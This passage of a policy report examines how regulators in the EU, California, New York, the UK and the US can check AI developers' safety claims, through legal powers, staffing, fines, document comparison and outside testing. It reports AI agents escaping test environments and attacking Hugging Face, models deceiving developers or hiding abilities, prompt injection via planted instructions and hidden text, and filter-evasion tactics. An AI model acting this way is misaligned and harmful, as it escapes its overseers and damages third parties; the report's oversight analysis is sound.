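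- The Commission can make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the developer could see which questions the testers asked and prepare the next model for them.

Together, these powers would let a checker obtain most of what it needs to verify a claim like Anthropic's that the Fable 5.1 filters "fully saturate" a test. The checker could demand the test examples and the discarded runs as documents, then attack the filters itself.

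Neither article mentions interviewing staff or entering offices, which are both important for finding out what a company left out of a report. But according to a commentary on Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI *systems*, including those a company builds on its own model. A chatbot would seem to qualify. A developer's lawyers would surely contest whether the office could use an inspection of the chatbot to learn about the model underneath.

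The act also doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and a first look at the evidence shows an infringement. To use that power in time, the AI Office must notice the problem in the provider's paperwork, or hear of it from someone else, within days.

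*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access and to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Negligence is enough, so a company that carelessly sends false figures can be fined even if it believed them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission gives the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

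### Who reads the reports in Brussels

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, July 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models at 36 people. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two figures for the unit may come from different months or count different contracts, but the difference matters little.

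The unit is small for its job on either figure. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions, so the unit has around four members per company. The same people also have to follow incident reports, discuss the code of practice with its signatories and prepare evaluations. Expertise in cybersecurity is more useful for judging whether a model's weights are safe from theft than for checking claims about biological weapons or about how much AI speeds up AI research.

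The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit, though the comparison is loose because other parts of the AI Office already do some of this supervision. The right number also depends on how many claims the office tries to verify itself.

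The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for evaluating a model. It can also prompt a demand for information if it gives good reasons. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to carry out an evaluation. But the members are outside advisers with other jobs, so although they add a lot of knowledge, they add far fewer working hours than the same number of employees would.

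The Commission publishes a call for other experts and can keep a standing list. It has to consider whether a candidate had a contract with any provider in the 12 months before the evaluation, but such a contract is not an automatic bar. This is a sensible precaution after what happened with client-paid auditors in Gujarat, but it may exclude experienced candidates. Organisations that know how to test frontier models have mostly learned by working with the developers, as SecureBio did with OpenAI. The Commission will therefore have to weigh an expert's experience against their ties to developers.

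In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was getting harder and needed talent, expertise and enough time. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year and relied on conversations with providers. An official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including a summary of training data that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The European Commission still describes these conversations, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues",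 as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office used those powers within a month of getting them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right for the first requests, because a spokesman had already said on 26 August that they had gone out, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

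The Commission sent some of the companies safety questions about how they protect their models and data centres against theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked what access outside evaluators get and what the companies do with their safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The Commission sent separate copyright requests to companies that had neither published the training-data summary nor joined the informal dialogues. Virkkunen said there were about 20 of these companies, but Mondaq and Nemko Digital both say more than 30.

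The question about outside evaluators was a good choice for an office with few engineers, because the office can compare the companies' answers with the evaluators' own records. The answers on security will be harder to check, because a company can describe its defences accurately and still have a vulnerability it doesn't know about, which someone would have to try to break in to find.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Both American companies had by then admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Some developers got no request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This saves effort, but it also means that a company can use talks to put off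 a formal demand, which would set a deadline and warn of a fine for a misleading answer.

None of this shows yet whether the AI Office can recognise a false answer. The requests are a preliminary step before any investigation, and the companies' replies are not public. The lawyers on Mondaq said to expect model evaluations, but the office has not yet used this power, which is its strongest.

### Two institutes that test by invitation

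The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in 2023 with an initial £100 million and has recruited many of its researchers from AI companies and universities. It has more than 100 technical staff, at least twice as many as the EU's safety unit. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 models, according to its own *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

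Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a much smaller team within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

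These arrangements can reveal flaws that a reporting law alone can't. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two new security flaws that, combined with a known way of hijacking AI agents, would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. A disaster agency that received only OpenAI's own account of the product's security could have missed both flaws, even after studying it closely.

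The developer decides whether the institutes see a model, which version they see and for how long. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told *Time* that August that it had given AISI access only after the release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to assess its models' risks before deployment, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking that pledge. Google disputed this. AISI had no power to order access or impose a fine, and an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid public disputes with them.

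AISI and CAISI can measure a model's abilities and compare the result with the developer's figure. But because developers give them access voluntarily, the institutes cannot demand records of the runs a developer discarded or the alarms its staff dismissed. They are therefore much better at testing claims about capabilities and safeguards than claims about procedures or incidents.

Models with open weights are an exception, because anyone can download them. In 2025, CAISI tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own computers without needing permission. It reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. But most of the strongest models are closed, and an institute without legal powers has to ask their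 developers for access.

### Powers against staff

Set side by side, the five arrangements show how rarely legal power and technical staff occur in the same place.

| Body | Documents it can demand | Right to test the model | People who can judge the evidence | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Cal OES and Attorney General | Incident reports and risk summaries; the Attorney General can subpoena more | None in SB 53 | At least one AI policy specialist at Cal OES; total unclear | Receives filings since January 2026; first annual report due from January 2027 |
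| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | Registrations and incident reports; the Attorney General brings cases | None in the RAISE Act | Not yet known | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU: AI Office | Anything necessary to assess compliance | Yes, up to weights and employee-level access | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit, plus a panel of up to 60 outside experts | Requests to more than 30 companies since August 2026 |
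| UK: AI Security Institute | None | Only with consent, or if the weights are open | More than 100 technical staff | Over 30 models tested by the end of 2025 |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Only with consent, or if the weights are open | Small specialist team | Joint tests with the UK institute; tests of DeepSeek's open models |

The EU comes closest to having both the legal power to check developers' reports and the staff to do it. It is short of staff, which is easier to fix than a lack of legal power, because a government can hire or borrow engineers within a year or two, while a new legal power usually takes longer. The AI Act came into force in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

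California could partly make up for its lack of technical staff by hiring outside experts. SB 53 does not stop the Attorney General from hiring an expert to read subpoenaed records, as lawyers routinely do in cases about medicines or bridges. But the expert would start only after somebody had complained, and could examine only what the company had written down.

### When a fine deters a false report

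A law can improve self-reports that nobody has checked, if companies expect that lying will cost them more than it gains. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment*. Applied to a safety report, it takes one line. Let *p* be the chance that somebody examines the report, *d* the chance that the examiner recognises a false statement as false, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company gains from the falsehood. A company that cares only about money is deterred if

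*p × d × F > G*

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover has a worrying test result. If it omits the result and reports that the model is safe, it can release the model a few weeks earlier and earn an extra $50 million. Suppose also that the authority examines half of all reports closely (*p* = 0.5) and that its examiners recognise one false report in five (*d* = 0.2). These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* or *d* for AI safety reports.

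Under SB 53 the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. With the assumed chances of examination and detection, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $100,000, against a gain of $50 million. Even if California had enough skilled staff to examine every report and catch every lie, the developer would expect to pay $1 million and keep $49 million. The state could try to count each false sentence or each day as a separate violation, but at the assumed chances it would take 500 violations for the expected penalty to match the gain.

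The EU's maximum fine of 3% comes to $600 million for the same company. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × $600 million, or $60 million, which is more than the company gains by lying. If examiners recognised only one false report in ten, the expected penalty would fall to $30 million and the company would profit from the lie. To deter this lie, the AI Office has to recognise at least one in six of the false reports it examines, which is close to the one in five assumed here.

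Becker pointed out that a government can save money on detection by raising the fine, since doubling *F* has the same effect on the expected penalty as doubling *d*. With *p* at 0.5 and a gain of $50 million, the fine needed to deter the lie rises like this as detection gets worse:

| Chance that the examiner recognises the falsehood (*d*) | Fine needed | Share of a $20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
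| 20% | $500 million | 2.5% |
| 5% | $2 billion | 10% |
| 1% | $10 billion | 50% |
| 0% | No fine is large enough | – |

The EU's 3% ceiling on fines is high enough only for the first row. A legislature could raise it, but courts tend to resist penalties that look out of proportion to the offence, and a company can't pay more than it has. Larger fines can't substitute for detection if the authority's staff would never recognise a false claim, because the expected fine is then zero whatever the maximum.

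A developer caught lying risks more than a fine. It may lose customers and face lawsuits from investors, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, which could easily cost more than 3% of turnover. These losses raise *F*, so California's position is not as weak as the $1 million cap suggests. They still depend on somebody recognising the lie, but that person need not work for the authority. If an employee or an outside tester might expose the falsehood, *d* is above zero even when the official reader does not understand the report.

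Other factors lower the expected cost. The authority has to prove its case, and in California it has to overcome the good-faith defence. It may settle for far less than the maximum or never act at all, as when the FDA went years without fining anyone for unreported trial results. The formula also assumes that the company knows its report is false. Fines do less to prevent honest mistakes, such as poor elicitation, although the EU's penalty for negligence gives companies some reason to check their own work.

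The chance of detection also varies widely between claims. A clerk will notice a missing safety framework nearly every time, so even SB 53's small fine gives a developer a reason to publish one. A false approval date might come out if somebody subpoenas the emails. If a developer gave its testers too little computing time and didn't disclose it, a reader without engineers or access to the logs would have almost no chance of noticing, so the developer could expect to avoid a penalty under either law.

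## Checking a report by reading it

A checking body without engineers can still catch some false and incomplete reports by reading them methodically. With little technical knowledge, it can check a report against a list of required contents, compare it with the developer's own safety framework, compare it with earlier reports and those of other developers, send written questions that carry a penalty for false answers, and require a named executive to sign it. These five checks are good at finding documents that are missing, late or contradictory, but a company that gives the same false account in every document will pass most of them.

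### A list of required contents

The list should contain yes-or-no questions, each with a due date and room for a quotation. For California, a lawyer could draft most of it in a day from a summary such as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). One question would be whether the safety framework describes how the developer assesses risk thresholds and uses national and international standards. Others would be whether the developer published a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before releasing it, and whether the latest summary of risks from internal use arrived on time. A clerk who answers "yes" copies out the sentence that justifies the answer, because a section with a promising heading may contain nothing substantive.

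The clerk should also save a dated copy of every document on the day it appears, because without one it is hard to prove later that a promise has changed. Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of company documents for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and found that companies often withdraw them or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

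This check finds omissions and late filings, much as a script found the overdue clinical trials, but a clerk would have to pass a complete, on-time filing even if its content were weak. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, points out that under SB 53 a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

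The list also has the same gaps as the law. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell outside the state's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, but if it hadn't, a clerk whose list matched the statute would not have noticed the omission.

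A checking body can also ask its own questions, and one of the most useful is whether the company tested the same version that it released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes 3,526 hours of attacks by expert testers on the filter that screens cybersecurity requests. The testers worked with two earlier models, GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI changed the filter's settings several times during the testing. The company discloses this and expects that a newer model would not change the results much. An engineer would have to judge whether that is right, but a reader without technical training can notice the mismatch and ask about it.

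### Comparison with the developer's own safety framework

Much of a safety framework consists of conditional promises. A reader can list each promise on its own line, with its trigger, the action, the deadline and the person who decides. The reader can then look in the system card for the triggers that the company says a model has met, and for the actions that should have followed. If a trigger appears without its action, the company has either broken the promise or left the action out of the report.

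The reader needs the policy that was in force on the release date because, as ARI notes, a company can drop a commitment under SB 53 simply by publishing an updated version.

The weakness of this check is that the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers its promise. If the company reports that the model is below the threshold, the promise doesn't apply and the reader has nothing to compare. Finding out whether the company is right requires tests.

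### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first launch at the High level for cybersecurity. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

The Midas Project based its case on a comparison of documents. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released the model.

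OpenAI had already answered this in a note in the system card, which said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal use of a model at the High level required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant that they are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

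The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts and differ over one condition:

| Reading | What triggers the safeguards | Did the model meet the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cyber capability | Yes, since OpenAI treated it as High | OpenAI owed the safeguards |
| OpenAI | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | No, in OpenAI's judgement | OpenAI did not owe them |

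If the Midas Project's reading is right, much of the remaining evidence is in OpenAI's own card. The company writes there that it monitors internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal use.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to succeed at sabotage. However, a lay reader can see that OpenAI treated two uncertain judgements differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached High for cybersecurity, but classified it as High because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, yet it concluded that the model fell short, based on its own experts' judgement and substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. If OpenAI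 had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it might have been required to have the safeguards even on its own reading.

The Midas Project made the related point that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The card itself reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI may not count long work on a task set by an expert as the kind of autonomy it meant, but the finding is a good reason to ask the company what kind it did mean.

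In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". It therefore knew that it would soon have to keep its promise, and it had more than two months to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses itself and may change, and to be honest about it.

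The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint had become public by mid-November 2026. If the case reached a court, the judge would have to decide what the sentence in the framework meant. If OpenAI were accused of making a misleading statement, it could also argue that its reading was reasonable and in good faith.

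This shows how much a vague promise protects the company that wrote it. Comparing the documents took no engineering skill and revealed a real conflict between them, but OpenAI could answer by explaining what it had meant. Ziosi lists the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the choices California has to make early. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A checking body could partly achieve this by sending each developer a blank table of triggers, actions and deadlines to fill in as soon as its framework arrives. The developer would then have to state its conditions before it knew which of them would be inconvenient.

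### Comparison with earlier reports and with other developers

A reader can compare two successive system cards and mark every dropped test, changed definition and weakened promise. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says that it no longer reports high-school and college-level hacking challenges because models have improved, and that technical problems limited it to 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI gave plausible reasons for these changes, but the comparison is most useful for finding changes that a company does not explain.

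Reading a report can also reveal text that the company has carried over without updating. The security section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card describes how OpenAI prevents theft of the model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from the previous year. This may be a harmless slip, but it gives a reader good reason to ask when someone last checked the description against the company's current defences.

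Later cards can help a reader find out what became of a disputed promise. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking also has a section on misalignment and internal use, so a reader can check whether the company kept the condition about long-range autonomy and whether it had found a better way to measure that autonomy. Comparing the cards will show a change of wording, but not whether the company dropped a test because it was obsolete or because the result was bad.

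Comparing developers' reports shows what a company could have reported. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with far fewer words and benchmarks, according to the commentary *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Length proves little, since a bad result can be hard to find in a long card. It is more telling when one company answers a specific question and another does not.

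Developers often have a fair reason not to publish security details, which could help a thief. Wang and colleagues looked for three disclosures about how companies protect model weights: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. For each, at least one company had published something. A checking body can therefore ask the other companies for similar statements without requesting anything that would obviously help an attacker. However, comparing developers will not reveal something they all leave out.

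### Written questions with a penalty for false answers

An authority can ask a company about information missing from its report. Suppose a system card doesn't state how many times a model escaped its test environment. The company hasn't published a false number, but once an authority asks for the number, the company has to give it, refuse, or risk a penalty for a false answer. In the EU, for example, a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply.

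Good questions ask for a number, a date, a name or a document, and define any word the company could interpret in its own favour. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a lawyer could ask when OpenAI first noticed the ambiguity, who raised it, and which drafts of the framework contained the condition about autonomy. The answers would help show whether the company had always meant what it later claimed, and judging them doesn't require understanding the model.

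A letter is the easiest way to question a developer, but it does not compel an answer. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026), accuses the company of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment really was isolated. They cited articles from Reuters and Tom's Hardware, which suggests how much even senior state lawyers depended on the press for their facts.

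California went further and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as a set of additional questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

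On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. In California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also complains that it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

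OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct.

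In the complaint, the Attorney General writes that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A lawyer can still compare the number with the incidents OpenAI has made public and ask about the difference.

Questions work less well when the company does not know the answer. OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If an authority had asked during the attack whether the agents were breaking into anyone's computers, OpenAI could have sincerely answered "no". A deliberate lie is also hard to catch if every document the authority sees agrees with it.

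### A named executive's signature

An authority can require a senior executive to sign a statement that the report is accurate and complete. This mainly serves to make someone inside the company check the report before it goes out, since a chief executive who faces personal penalties will usually want written assurances from the people who ran the tests. The signature does not reveal faults by itself, but investigators can later demand those assurances.

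American company law has used this method since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify their financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors still have to prove what the signatory knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the rule, over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

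New York's financial regulator has a version that might suit AI reports better. Under its cybersecurity rule, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign an annual form. They either certify that the firm materially complied or acknowledge that it did not and explain where it fell short. This lets executives sign truthfully even when the firm has not complied. AI developers could have the same choice, and the technical lead's signature would make it harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance.

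A signature is most useful on specific statements. An executive can truthfully sign that a model is "safe" while knowing little about it, because the word has no agreed meaning. It is riskier to sign that the report includes every completed test for biological weapons skills, including those with results the company disliked. Even then, the executive may sign a false statement in good faith, and a dishonest team can deceive its own management as well as the authority.

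### Scores for what companies disclose

Academics and campaign groups have scored many developers at once by checking their documents. Wang and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They split eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and gathered what each company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside research. Two scorers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, backing each score with a source and a quotation, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

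OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. Eleven of the companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score low because it is secretive rather than because it behaves badly. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company may protect its weights well without saying so. OpenAI lost a point because it had not documented a programme for detecting insider threats. Its later GPT-5.3-Codex card mentions "Insider-Risk programs", and a sentence like that might be enough to earn the point, even if the company's security had not changed.

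High scores are also unreliable as evidence of good conduct. The companies averaged 92.2% on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated sound and images, but half of them did not make models that produce sound or images, so the commitment required nothing of them. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. California now accuses OpenAI, which had the highest score, of misleading the public about safety.

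A reader can catch some errors with simple arithmetic, including one in the paper itself. Its summary gives an average score of 17% for weight security, but its results section gives 22.9%. With three indicators for 16 companies, there are 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored nothing and three scored two points each. The other two scored lower than those three, so they got at most one point each. The total is therefore at most 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%, so the summary's figure is the right one if the scores for individual companies are correct.

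The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of disclosures, from training data and computing power to how people use a model after release. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell to about 40 points, from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may come from new indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A high transparency score should not be treated as a measure of safety. IBM does not make the most capable models, so it has fewer dangerous capabilities to report on.

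The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has outside experts give companies letter grades for its AI Safety Index. The experts read evidence on each company, including its answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received grades in the D range. The experts judge whether a company's efforts are good enough as well as whether it has described them, which makes the grades more informative but also more dependent on who is on the panel. They still can't inspect most of the companies' internal records.

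A small checking body will find the evidence behind these scores more useful than the rankings. Wang and colleagues published a justification for each of their 480 scores. An official can look up the items on which a company scored zero, check whether it has since published anything on them, and write questions about the remaining gaps.

### Language models as readers

A safety framework and several system cards can run to hundreds of pages, and a small office may not have time to compare them. A language model can extract the promises from a framework, search a card for matching actions and list the differences from the previous card. Wang and colleagues asked Perplexity, a search service that uses a language model, what each company had done on each indicator, then opened the links and judged the documents themselves. They chose Perplexity because it was better at finding new relevant documents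 than the alternatives they tried, but they did not measure how many it missed.

Researchers have measured language models' accuracy on related tasks. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Bill Marino, Rosco Hunter and colleagues had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Legal experts and several language models then judged whether each system complied with particular articles of the EU AI Act, and the best models' judgements came close to the experts'. In *Large Language Models* (2024), David Rodriguez and colleagues reported a score above 93% for identifying data practices in privacy policies, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

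Both results are encouraging, but a real system card is much longer than an excerpt and is written with legal advice. People may also disagree about the right answer. Wang and colleagues' two human scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of their judgements, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. A program's accuracy on such questions depends heavily on whose answers count as correct. Accuracy will be higher on plain matters, such as whether a required section is missing, than on whether a company "empowers" its safety team.

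An office can measure the program's accuracy itself by planting errors in old reports and counting how many the program finds. It can delete a required section from one report, change a threshold in another and weaken a promise in a third. The test should also include real errors, such as the inconsistency in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another.

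False alarms matter less than missed faults if the program has to quote the passages behind each alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has broken four of its 200 promises, and that a program catches 90% of broken promises and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The program would raise about 13 alarms, three or four of them real. A clerk could look up all 13 in an afternoon, so even a moderately accurate program can save a lot of reading. The office would have to check a random sample of the promises the program passed, to learn what it tends to miss.

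Many of the strongest language models are made by the developers whose reports the office has to judge. Using OpenAI's model to read a confidential filing from Anthropic, or from OpenAI itself, creates a conflict of interest and might expose the document. The office can avoid sending filings to a developer by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It should also remove hidden text from filings, since a company could use it to give the model instructions, and a person should make the final judgement.

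Developers can use the same programs before they file, to fix a missing heading, a wrong date or a contradiction between two documents. This would improve honest reports, but it could also let a dishonest company remove inconsistencies that might have exposed its dishonesty.

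## Testing the model from outside

A checking body can buy access to a developer's model like any other customer and test it directly, even if the developer has removed every contradiction from its documents. Developers sell access mainly through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model and collect the answers. A tester with this access can't see the model's weights, the settings of its filters or, in many cases, its reasoning. From the answers alone, a tester can disprove some of the developer's claims but can rarely prove that the model is safe.

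### Reproducing a developer's figure

Suppose a developer reports that its filters block at least 99.9% of requests for help with hacking. To check this, a tester chooses requests, tries to get them past the filters, scores the answers and compares the result with the developer's figure.

Choosing the requests takes an expert who knows what would help an attacker. The expert should write new ones, because the developer may have trained its filters on public ones, and should use the developer's definition of harm so that the two figures are comparable. Tests of ability often also need a human comparison, which adds to the cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation tried out its puzzle games on about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session. That comes to about $57,500 before bonuses if each person attended one session.

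Elicitation requires an engineer. To test the filters, the engineer disguises requests, splits them over several messages or translates them. Testing the model's abilities involves building a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and stores its notes. The computing can be expensive. ARC Prize paid between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Tasks with an answer key are easy to score. Deciding whether an answer gives an attacker real help takes judgement, so two experts should label a sample independently, even if a language model grades the rest. Any comparison of scores must then allow for sampling error. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 tasks.

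Ordinary customer access is better for testing claims about safeguards than claims about dangerous abilities. Anthropic's figure of 245 working attacks on Firefox came from Mythos 5.1. A customer who gave the same Firefox crashes to the public version, Fable 5.1, would mostly be measuring its filters.

The developer's terms of service can also restrict outside testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that six restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing uses. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a ban in July 2025, and news reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The paper recommends a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. Without one, a university testing a model for a regulator could lose its account partway through.

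### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the tester sends 300 harmful requests and the filters block them all. If the filters miss a share *p* of such requests, the chance of *n* blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials the bound is 3/300, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the filters miss at most 1% of such requests. The developer's claim of 99.9% implies a miss rate of at most 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 trials without a miss to support.

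Disproving the claim takes much less testing. If the filters missed only one request in 1,000, three or more misses in 300 trials would happen in fewer than one test in 250. A tester who sees three misses therefore has strong evidence that the developer's figure is wrong, at least for requests of that kind.

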